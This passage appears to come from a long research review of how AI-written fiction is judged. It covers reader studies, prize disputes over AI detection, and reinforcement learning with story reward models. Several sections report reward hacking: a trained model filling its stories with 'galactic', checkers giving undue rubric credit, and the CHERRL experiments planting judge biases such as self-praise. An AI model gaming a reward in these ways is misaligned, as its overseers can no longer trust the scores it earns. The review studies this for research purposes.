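| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 3.20 | 1.68 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 2.21 | 2.96 |
| AI judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 2.01 | 3.74 |

The experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher for creativity than the AI stories, while the non-experts rated the AI stories higher by almost as much. The AI judges also rated the AI stories higher, by a wider margin than the non-experts did.

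The experts' marks also fitted the automatic measures better, though only loosely. Human stories scored higher for novelty, surprise and diversity, which the researchers calculated mostly from distances in meaning between words, sentences or whole stories. AI stories scored higher for complexity, with a wider vocabulary and more elaborate sentences. The best predictor of the experts' creativity marks was how much a story's meaning differed from that of other stories written from the same three words. Non-experts and AI judges tended to give such distinctive stories lower marks, and stories with a wider vocabulary higher marks. The surprise measure had only a small effect on the experts' marks, and the novelty measure had no detectable effect.

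This analysis can't show that ordinary readers dislike distinctive stories. It pooled the human and AI stories without accounting for who wrote them, and the AI stories were both wordier and more alike. Anyone who preferred the AI stories for any reason would therefore appear to dislike distinctiveness. Part of the gap between experts and non-experts may also come from how many of these stories they had read. Each expert read all 431, in which the AI models used the phrase "in the heart of the" 33 times, while the average non-expert read about 14 and had much less chance to notice the repetition.

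The non-experts gave the AI stories high marks for creativity, but they didn't necessarily enjoy them more. They guessed correctly 81 per cent of the time whether a person or an AI had written a story. When explaining their guesses, they called human stories "more enjoyable" and AI stories "wordy" and "convoluted". Perhaps they considered elaborate prose creative but didn't want to read more of it.

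Like the experts, the non-expert readers tended to give higher marks for creativity to stories they found more surprising, but they were more surprised by the AI stories.

*AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry* (Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, 2024) had already found that non-expert readers couldn't reliably tell poems by famous poets from ChatGPT's imitations, and rated the imitations more highly. Porter and Machery argued that the AI poems were simpler and conveyed their themes more directly, while readers could mistake the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. Simplicity can't explain the scores for the five-sentence stories, because the AI models wrote more complex sentences than the human writers did. Both results would make sense if non-experts reward a style they immediately recognise as literary.

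### How fine-tuning changed the experts' verdict

Experts at that time thought much less of AI writing. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked experienced writers to judge stories on fourteen yes-or-no tests of creativity. Stories by language models passed far fewer tests than stories by professional authors.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a different result from Chakrabarty's previous comparison. In this experiment, 28 writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers were current or former students of Master of Fine Arts programmes, the usual American training for novelists and poets. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts by the author being imitated and a detailed account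 of what should happen in the passage. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

The 28 writers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and never judged their own. College-educated readers without special training did the same. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, give the share of pairs in which most judges thought the AI passage was better written:

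| Judges | AI given instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| General readers | 56.0% | 68.9% |

The general readers often said they chose a passage because it flowed well or was easier to follow. One of them asked of an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long?" Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. But one expert, after learning that they had chosen AI passages, admitted they had looked mainly for readability and worried that they had picked the easier passage over the more unusual one.

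Default wording partly explains why the experts changed their minds. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 per cent of the passages written from instructions alone but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. When passages were written from instructions alone, the experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more likely to be AI text, and cliché density accounted for 16.4 per cent of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. Most of the experts' objection must therefore have had causes other than clichés. General readers did not mark down passages that looked like AI text, with or without fine-tuning.

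These comparisons don't test whether readers prefer surprising plots, because both passages in each pair described the same events. A good imitation of Marilynne Robinson also isn't especially surprising to someone who knows her novels. Fine-tuning replaced the model's habits with another writer's, which the experts preferred.

Agreement among the general readers on quality was also barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08 for passages written from instructions and 0.12 for fine-tuned ones. The experts' kappas were 0.41 and 0.67. An average over the general readers could therefore hide groups with opposite tastes, or many people with no strong preference.

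Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54 per cent preferred the AI text. But the quiz had only five pairs, according to Ludditus' *I might not be human, after all*, so even with that many readers, the result depends heavily on which ten passages the newspaper chose.

### A contest and a prize in 2026

Contest judges read whole stories, but they can miss what a set of stories has in common. The 2026 Unslop contest was for AI-written fiction, and a commenter on the results says each entry had to come from a single prompt, with no editing. An early reaction in The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* was that the work was "not slop, but it's also not especially good", but ChatGPT rated it very highly.

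In *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a forum thread about the contest, an unnamed commenter quotes Gwern Branwen's argument that many of the stories could be read as allegories about AI. In "The Tallyman", for example, a supernatural debt collector must take exactly what it is owed, and shows something close to regret. Branwen reads the collector as a chatbot whose rules prevent it from acting on its conscience. Most of the judges hadn't noticed such allegories in the semifinalists, and none had expected them. The stories ranged from urban horror to martial arts comedy, and Branwen suspects that models can vary the genre while still returning to their own recurring themes.

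If that is right, a story can seem fresh to a careful reader even if it is what the model writes by default. Some forum readers were unconvinced. One had just read "The Tallyman", couldn't find the moral, and thought the reader was more likely to be the one with the obsession. People were also telling stories about powerful beings bound by strict rules long before chatbots existed. A fair test would mix these stories with human-written ones in the same genres and ask people who haven't heard the theory what each is about.

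The dispute over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was about whether a style was fresh or worn out. In May 2026 "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, became the Caribbean regional winner, and readers online accused Nazir of using AI. Pangram flagged the story and two other winners. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, examined the writers' drafts, notes and timestamped documents and concluded that they had not used AI. Nazir then won the overall prize, from 7,806 entries. Louise Doughty, the chair of the judges, called the story "an original piece" (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026).

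The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* criticizes the flagged stories for metaphors that have no connection with what comes next, and infers that the judges hadn't read much AI prose. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write "non-standard" English. Nazir replied, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Short Story Accused of Being AI-written Goes on to Win*, that detectors treat polished writing as a sign of AI, although AI learned from human writers.

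The case shows that a story's originality depends on what a reader has read before. A prize jury can find devices original that seem stale to people who read a lot of chatbot prose, even when a person wrote the story. After the Foundation's review, the case can't serve as an example of judges falling for AI text. The Caine Prize for African writing went through a similar dispute that autumn, and Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026) reports that a review found no evidence of AI use there either.

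When people judge a story after it has been accused of being AI-written, they may be reacting partly to the accusation. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes research in which people judged AI-assisted writing less authentic and enjoyable even when the content was identical. *Know Your Author* (2026), however, found no reliable difference in ratings between short stories with a human label, an AI label and no label.

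### Professional writers against an AI judge

Surge AI sells human evaluation to AI developers, so it profits if they distrust automatic scores. For its Hemingway-bench leaderboard, experienced writers such as screenwriters, poets and copyeditors made over 5,000 blind comparisons between models' responses. Surge AI says that EQ-Bench's AI judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is worse than tossing a coin. The phrase "as little as" suggests that 43% is the lowest of several figures, and Surge AI doesn't say how many comparisons it is based on.

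Its examples are more informative, though Surge chose them. One prompt asked for a short story about going from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The model that ranked second on EQ-Bench at the time wrote a response with four metaphors in its first five sentences, which an expert called "excessive to the point of parody". The same expert cited "More like a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past" as one of its nonsensical literary devices. All the experts preferred a response from Gemini 3 Flash. EQ-Bench's judge preferred the overwritten story on seven of nine criteria, including originality and avoiding clichés. It marked the story down for verbosity and poetic overload, but the other seven criteria outweighed those two.

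The experts also disliked predictable stories. One criticised a story about a missing cat for its timid ginger cat and lonely old lady. Another preferred a story that initially made no sense over one full of "expected and predictable details". These writers seem to have wanted stories that were neither obvious nor overdone. However, Hemingway-bench also covers emails and business documents, so its rankings don't measure taste in fiction alone.

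### How much surprise, and what kind?

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed a theory in the 1970s that allows for both complaints. It holds that people like a work more as its novelty and complexity increase, up to a point, and then like it less. The likelihood trap follows a similar pattern, with ratings highest for wording that was neither too probable nor too improbable.

Readers' enjoyment can peak at different levels of novelty, so experts and non-experts could disagree about a story without either group disliking surprise. Suppose novelty runs from 0 to 10, and a story loses points equal to the square of its distance from the reader's peak. The inherited house story has a novelty of 3 and the card game story has a novelty of 6. A casual reader whose peak is 4 takes 1 point off the house story and 4 off the card game story, so prefers the house story. An editor whose peak is 7 takes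 16 points off the house story and 1 off the card game story, so prefers the card game story.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because moving the peak afterwards can explain almost any result. A real test would measure each story's novelty separately and predict each reader's peak in advance, perhaps from how much fiction they read.

Berlyne's curve concerns the amount of novelty. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, argue that what matters is whether the rest of the story justifies the surprise. They call surprising choices that fit the story excellent, and surprising choices that don't fit noise. Predictable choices are formulaic if they fit and mediocre if they don't. Their measure is a standard quantity called mutual information:

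I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

X is a choice the writer makes, and Y is everything that constrains it, including character, plot, diction and theme. H(X) is a reader's uncertainty about the choice before knowing those constraints, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the reader knows them. One of the paper's examples comes from the film *L.A. Confidential*, in which a detective insults a woman he takes for a prostitute made up to look like a film star. She is actually the star. Few viewers expect this, but earlier scenes have set up both the prostitution ring and the detective's ignorance of Hollywood.

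The formula averages over possible choices. A single choice's score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its probability given the story to its probability beforehand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a brass key opens a locked box in 80 per cent of stories, and the events of this one raise that probability to 95 per cent. That choice scores only 0.25 bits. If knowing the brothers raises the probability of staking the key at cards from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent, that choice scores about 9 bits. If the key starts to sing, and nothing in the story made that more likely, it scores 0.

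Zou and Xu also claim that enough constraints make a choice surprising automatically. The locked box is a counterexample, since it was a likely choice to begin with and the story only made it likelier. They could answer that a formulaic story satisfies only some of the constraints, as they say of the tightly plotted but hollow "well-made plays" of the nineteenth century. But that answer would make the claim impossible to refute, because anyone could say the same of any predictable story.

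So far only Zou and Xu have tested their proposal, in one small experiment. They made systematically worse versions of 20 literary passages in Chinese and English, then scored both versions using the probabilities of a small language model, Qwen1.5-7B, in place of an ideal reader's. The original scored higher in all 20 pairs. This suggests that the measure can distinguish good prose from damaged prose, but testing the theory's main claim would require asking readers whether they prefer surprising stories to competent conventional ones.

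### Whose taste should the score follow?

A developer has to choose an audience before judging whether a score still measures its target. If a developer had used the AI judges' creativity marks to choose among the five-sentence stories, the choices would mostly have suited the non-experts and disappointed the experts, so the marks would have been a usable proxy only for the non-experts' preferences. Even then, they would have overstated the AI stories' lead, since the AI judges put those stories 1.85 points ahead and the non-experts only about 1.2.

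Combining the audiences can favour a story that is neither group's favourite. With the casual reader's peak at 4 and the editor's at 7, the story with the highest average liking has a novelty of 5.5. If nine casual readers vote for every editor, that figure falls to 4.3. A reward model trained on a general crowd's choices would then push stories toward the familiar end of the scale, which would be right for most of the crowd but look like a decline to editors.

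Even casual readers may tire of the kind of story they rated highly once they have read enough of it. The experiments asked people to rate or compare individual texts, and nobody measured how opinions changed over a long series of stories by one model. On Berlyne's account, each new story about an inherited house is less novel than the last, so a reader who liked the first may be bored by the tenth, while a score that marks each story separately stays the same. Researchers could test this by having people read a dozen stories from one model in random order and rate each one as they finish it. If ratings fall fastest for the kind of story the score favours, the score is misleading even for readers who like familiar fiction.

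## What happens to fiction when a model is trained on a score?

Reinforcement learning scores many thousands of stories in this way, each one separately, and updates the model after every batch. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model like this with a reward model for fiction, almost all of its stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Training on the score had made the stories more alike, as the optimisation claim predicts. But unlike a locked box of letters, "galactic" isn't an obvious default, so it matters where such a habit comes from.

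### Two hundred steps of rising reward

The researchers started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that had already been through its general training. They took 12,414 prompts and a reward model from LitBench. At each of 200 steps, the language model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scored all 512, for a total of 102,400 stories.

To estimate quality separately from the reward, the researchers used EQ-Bench's creative writing prompts. An AI judge, GLM 5.2, marked 96 stories on 22 criteria, which gave each version of the model a score out of 100. As in the over-optimisation curves, the reward kept rising throughout training, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the last step.

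No people rated these stories, so the fall of about four points could partly reflect GLM 5.2's preferences. Repetition can be measured without a judge, by counting words. The researchers counted "galactic" in stories written for 971 prompts that they hadn't used in training, and describe the result as a collapse to one theme. Repetition also spread to the reasoning that the model writes before each story, although the reward model doesn't score that reasoning. The share of these passages that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1 per cent at the start to 59 per cent by the end.

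A small advantage, repeated often enough, can produce this kind of collapse. If a word appears in 1 story out of 100 and each training step raises its odds by 5 per cent, it will appear in about 10 per cent of stories after 50 steps, 57 per cent after 100 and more than 99 per cent after 200. Real training is less regular than this invented example. But once all 16 drafts for a prompt contain the word, it no longer gives any of them an advantage, and the program has no draft without it to favour.

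### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues built a method called Dynalize to catch such habits as they form. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts, with labels showing which ones scored above their group's average. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring stories and can add one penalty to a list, provided that the flaw appears under at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it. A smaller model then checks every new story against the whole list. If no story in a step triggers a penalty, the program removes it. The reward becomes:

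reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A story that scores 12 and triggers three penalties gets 10.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, losing half a point lowers a story's predicted chance of beating an equally good rival from 50 to 38 per cent.

| Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
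| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Taken literally, the 1.26 gap between the reward model's scores means that readers would choose the story from the model trained without penalties about 78 per cent of the time, but the benchmark's judge favoured the model trained with them. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, so some of the improvement on the benchmark may come from training the model to suit GLM 5.2. The researchers ruled this out for a second task, in which the model wrote replies as a clinical counsellor, by having two other AI judges mark the same conversations. They didn't repeat that check for fiction.

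By step 180 the method had found 15 flaws in the stories. Some were conventional, such as sentimental epilogues, a sceptic who gives in after one short speech, or a guilty hero who learns that the harm they did secretly saved many lives. Others were far from conventional, such as stray characters from a foreign script in the middle of a sentence, or a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent. Excessive length came up repeatedly. The reward model seems to have favoured some unconventional content as well as some conventional content. The list also depends on what GLM 5.2 classes as a flaw, and its instructions named length and templated structure as typical examples.

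None of the listed penalties mentions "galactic". The closest, added at step 40, covers stakes that grow to a cosmic scale. The model that applies the penalties is given only one story at a time, so it can penalise a feature repeated across stories only if GLM 5.2 has described that feature as a flaw in its own right. This approach worked for one verbal habit in the counselling task. Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. With penalties, it grew at the same rate until one for that kind of opening took effect.

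Correcting the reward model itself was less successful. For the counselling task, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs of replies to the reward model's training data, each with one good reply and one that showed a flaw they had already caught. When they trained a language model on the corrected scores, its benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the flaws that appeared were new.

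### A composite reward that improved the stories

In *POLARIS*, training on a composite score produced better stories, according to both AI judges and human readers. The researchers started with Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model from the same family, and 1,388 prompts that they had worked out backwards from published short stories. At each step, Gemini 3 Flash marked the model's drafts on six merits and ten faults:

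raw score = merits (up to 100) − faults (up to 151) + bonus (up to 8) − extra penalty (up to 8)

The merits include a distinctive voice and vivid sensory detail. The researchers found that models trained to score higher on these merits wrote purple prose, much like the invented students who add sensory detail to every object, so they added overwrought language to the list of faults. They identified two other faults, generic language and predictable plots, by comparing AI stories with human ones.

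Short stories caused a different problem. They gave the judge fewer sentences in which to find faults, so their scores came out too high. The researchers corrected for this with a penalty for missing the requested length and a factor that shrinks the reward of short stories. Leaving out some upper and lower limits and a penalty for nearly empty responses, the reward is:

reward = (raw score ÷ 108 − 1.5 × repetition − 0.8 × length error) × √(length ÷ requested length)

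Suppose the brief asks for 2,000 words, and two stories without repetition both get a raw score of 54, half the maximum. One is 2,000 words long and earns a reward of 0.5. The other is 500 words long, so its length error is about 0.7 after a tolerance of 350 words. That error subtracts 0.56, which brings the reward to about −0.06, and the square root then halves it to about −0.03. The repetition term covers phrases and lines that recur within one story, but not anything that recurs from one story to the next.

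The program also grouped the published story for each prompt with the model's five drafts and scored it the same way. If the published story beat the drafts' average, training made the model more likely to produce it. This gave the model an example to learn from even when its own drafts all scored about the same, and moved it toward something a person had written. On the researchers' rubric, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the average rose from 18.5 for the original model to 49.7 after training without the published stories and 52.1 with them, so most of the gain came from the composite reward. The published stories averaged 68.7.

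The stories also became less conventional when judged the same way. The average penalty for generic language fell from 4.3 to 0.4, and the EQ-Bench Longform mark for unsurprising writing fell by about half. The score for purple prose fell only from 15.5 to 14.5 out of 20, despite the new penalty.

Two people with experience in copyediting or freelance writing then separately scored each of 60 texts, three models' responses to each of 20 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. The researchers compared the scores. The trained model scored higher than the original in 23 of 40 comparisons, tied in 8 and scored lower in 9. Against a model three times its size, it scored higher in 14, tied in 13 and scored lower in 13.

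The readers often disagreed. One gave a ghost story 4 out of 5 and called it "deeply creative", while the other gave it 1 and called it "Just bizarre". The story's automatic score was almost 83 out of 100. Many of the prompts weren't for fiction. One reader gave full marks to a wedding speech with an automatic score of 95, but added that the models' outputs were "generic when viewed side by side".

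*POLARIS* avoided the decline that Baldo and colleagues saw, possibly because it involved much less optimisation. Its model wrote about 6,400 drafts during training, a sixteenth as many as theirs, and its scores on test prompts were still rising when training stopped. With more training, the same reward might have led to a decline or to some new verbal habit.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also reports success with a learned reward. Its reward model analyses two stories in writing before choosing one, and its choices matched human judgments 68 per cent of the time. A story model trained on its choices outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro in overall story quality. Part of the reward model's training data came from professional screenwriters, who chose the better story in each of more than 4,000 pairs. For the rest, the researchers used pairs for which several leading AI models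 chose the same story, regardless of which story they were shown first. That filter removes mistakes made by only one model, but it preserves any preference the models share, including any for familiar stories.

### Checker errors and incomplete rubrics

A rising score can mislead because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by training models to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an AI checker marked as met.

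To measure checker error, the researchers compared two checkers with a panel of three leading AI models. They counted how often all three panel members disagreed with the checker on criteria for which it had only recently begun to give credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training on the medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger checker, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, so better checking greatly reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

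About a third of the errors gave credit for something an answer had only implied or had left out. Most of the others gave credit for meeting part of a criterion, or for something related to it. This complicates the argument that checking favours obvious uses of a brass key, which depends on checkers missing what a story implies. On the original model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini gave undue credit on 10.3 per cent of criteria and wrongly refused it on 6.8 per cent. If a checker made similar mistakes with stories, a model might learn to mention a door and something metallic without quite including a key, which would make its stories vague rather than obvious.

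A good checker can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical answers from the original model with those from a model trained with the stronger checker. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when judging without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual accuracy.

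The rubrics may explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 per cent to checking accuracy or avoiding faults. A model could raise its reward by adding material, and by the end of training its medical answers were nearly three times as long. However, the judgments without the rubric weren't completely neutral, because the instructions told the panel to mark down long lists with several errors. That is reasonable for medical advice but counts against the trained model's style. Human judges didn't make the same comparison.

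Factual accuracy matters less in a short story, but the imbalance between things to include and things to avoid may carry over. A brief with ten required elements is mostly a list of things to include, so training on it could produce crowded stories that name all ten, just as the medical answers became crowded with facts. The *POLARIS* rubric gives more weight to faults, which account for 151 of its 251 main points. That may have helped keep its stories from filling up with whatever earned credit.

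Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model answer with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned the rubric's criteria in training. With the weak checker, the difference stopped shrinking or grew around the time the panel's scores peaked, even though the checker's scores kept rising. But this sign can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. With the stronger checker, the difference kept shrinking in a model whose answers the panel liked less overall.

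### Biases added on purpose

In most experiments, researchers don't know the judge's biases in advance and have to infer them from what the model starts doing. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge instead. Their environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an AI judge's ordinary score whenever a response contains a chosen feature. They tested four features on instruction-following tasks and health questions, using a small model, Qwen3-4B.

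In six of the eight combinations, the feature spread while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The table shows the training step at which the researchers estimate that this began:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Did not happen | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed format | 301 | Did not happen |

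How soon a feature spread was related to its association with the ordinary score in the first 60 steps. In both tasks, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good responses as in poor ones, and self-praise took longest to spread. Particular words and blessing phrases appeared about equally often in good and poor responses and spread much sooner. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two cases where the feature did not spread, the model almost never produced it, so the judge had little chance to reward it. The link between timing and score is only suggestive because it rests on six cases.

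If CHERRL's finding holds for stories, a model's existing habits affect which of a judge's biases matter. Suppose a judge gives the same small bonus to stories about inherited houses and to stories told backwards. A model that often writes about inherited houses but never tells a story backwards will start earning the first bonus immediately and may never discover the second. Training could then make inherited houses more common even though the two bonuses are equal. A score could plausibly strengthen a model's defaults in this way, but CHERRL didn't test this on fiction.

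The bonus for particular words is the closest match to "galactic". Those words were unrelated to quality, and the model learned to use them because they raised its score. The effects also extended beyond the training task. On WritingBench, the original model scored 4.5 out of 10. The model trained to follow instructions scored 4.4 without any added bias and 3.9 with the bonus for particular words.

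### When an unusual word becomes the default

In these experiments, the model moves toward whatever the score overvalues, if its drafts contain enough of it to be rewarded. The experiments don't show a general drift toward the stories a model wrote before training. If a reward model overvalues stories in which a sceptic converts after one speech, training will produce more of that familiar plot turn. If it overvalues ornament or length, the stories may become ornate or long without becoming conventional. *POLARIS* suggests that training can also reduce familiar wording and plots when the rubric penalises them and the judge can detect them.

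Training can turn an unusual feature into a default. After 200 steps the model was routinely writing "galactic", though the word could still seem fresh to someone reading only one story. Perplexity could be misleading in the same way if researchers measured it with the original model, which would probably assign the word a low probability in a story about a baker. The trained model would assign it a higher probability, and would very likely use it again in its next story, about a lighthouse keeper.

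## Why do generated stories resemble one another?

The lighthouse keeper is one of the most common characters in generated fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models for 20,000 stories, and just over half included a lighthouse. Any one of these stories might deserve a good score, and most metrics score each story separately.

### Elias, Mara and Elara

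The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model answered each of five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times. Hamilton and Mimno used another model to pick out the characters' names, settings and professions, then found the smallest group of words that accounted for most of the repetition. The 11 words were the names Elias, Mara and Elara; the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor; and one setting, the lighthouse. At least one of these words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

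The table shows how many times each model used four of the words per million words of fiction, compared with 2,700 contemporary English novels:

| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

All four models write about lighthouses, but Gemini, GPT and OLMo each use a different name most often, and Claude rarely uses any of those three names.

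People rarely choose the same setting. Only 235 of 272,600 human stories from the WritingPrompts forum mention a lighthouse, fewer than one in a thousand. The comparison is a little unfair, because the people answered many different prompts, while the models answered almost the same one every time. Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but they give no figures.

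### What a score for one story leaves out

Suppose a judge gives a competent lighthouse story 8 out of 10. The hundredth such story also gets 8, because the judge scores it without reading the other ninety-nine. A model that writes a hundred lighthouse stories earns the same average as one that writes a hundred different stories of equal quality. The same happens in training, where each output of a collapsed model can score well by itself, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out.

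A score like this neither rewards nor penalizes repetition directly. But if lighthouse stories average 8.1 and all others average 8.0, a model gets the highest average by writing only lighthouse stories. Training can amplify a small advantage like this until the favored element dominates, as "galactic" did in Baldo and colleagues' stories.

Scoring one output at a time is also the norm. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, examined 67 papers on benchmarks from two conferences and found that over 90 per cent judged a model by a single answer to each prompt. Their own benchmark collects ten answers and counts how many are distinct. Two answers count as the same if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names isn't a new story. A second measure, called utility, combines variety with quality. It assumes that after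 each answer the user asks for another with probability p, set at 0.8, and it gives no credit for repeats:

utility = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − pᵏ) × (q₁ + p × q₂ + p² × q₃ + …)

Here k is the number of answers, and each q is one answer's quality score out of 10, or zero if that answer repeats an earlier one. Ten different stories of quality 8 have a utility of 8, while ten lighthouse stories of the same quality have a utility of about 1.8 because only the first counts.

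Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers out of ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. The most varied model, Llama 3.2 1B, was one of the smallest and averaged 6.74, but its answers were poor enough that its utility was only 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27. These models are now old, and the figures aren't specific to fiction, since the prompts include rolling imaginary dice and naming African capitals. The most informative result is that three of the models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers when they were shown their previous answers and had to give a different one. The models could evidently produce alternatives, but rarely did so when each request started afresh.

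### The policeman and the second left

Generated stories repeat plots as well as names and settings. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. The policeman did this in none of GPT-4's 100 continuations. He told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 continuations mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

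To measure such repetition, the researchers cut a story into short segments and had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point. GPT-4 checked how many of the continuations contained a plot development like the one in a given segment. The segment's score is the negative logarithm of that share, averaged over the starting points, with more weight on the earlier ones. A development that appears in half of the continuations scores 0.7, and one in a twentieth scores 3. In tests on 100 story openings from the WritingPrompts forum and summaries of television episodes, the human versions scored well above those by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. LLaMA-3's plots scored almost as low when GPT-4 wrote the alternatives, so the two models' plots also resembled each other.

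This score measures familiar content rather than familiar wording. When Xu and colleagues had a model paraphrase ten human stories, the stories' perplexity fell by 15 per cent, but their plot score fell by only 4 per cent. The plot score also correlated at 0.55 with how surprising four readers found each segment. However, the comparison with people is lopsided because models wrote all the alternatives, so a plot that a hundred people would think of but GPT-4 wouldn't counts as unique.

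The main objection to a better-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), was that it lacked a proper human comparison. The study collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and reported detailed results for 25 models. It scored how similar two responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

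Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that any two answers to the same request will be fairly similar. They took pairs of responses with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of these also had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a request does not explain all of the similarity. They also noted that people have compared time to a river since antiquity. In their own sample of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent used the river. They accept that this is a heavy concentration, but say nobody knows whether people given the same request would produce more varied answers.

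In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from the WritingPrompts forum, with four human stories for each, and had ten models write short stories from the same prompts. They then compared stories in threes, asking which of two candidates had a narrative closer to that of a reference story. An automatic method made most of these judgments and agreed with human annotators 82 per cent of the time. When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, that candidate was usually judged closer, in 80 to 90 per cent of cases for most models. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, the human candidate was judged closer only 30.8 per cent of the time.

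A person's story was more likely to resemble a model's story than another person's. D K and Hatzel suggest that the leading models write something like an average of human narratives, fairly close to each of them but without their differences. This may be why the models' stories do well when readers or judges see them one at a time.

### The search through OLMo's training data

Hamilton and Mimno tried to find out where the lighthouses came from. Most developers keep their training data secret, but the data for OLMo 3 are public. The model first learned to predict text from about 3.9 billion documents, mostly written by people. The 11 words are rare there, with "Elara" appearing 0.7 times per million words. Developers then turned this base model into an assistant through further stages, known as post-training. Hamilton and Mimno used a classifier to find 78,958 stories in the post-training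 data, and only 3,053 of these contained any of the 11 words. The share differed by stage:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Stories | Share with any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses to imitate | 68,674 | 3.0% |
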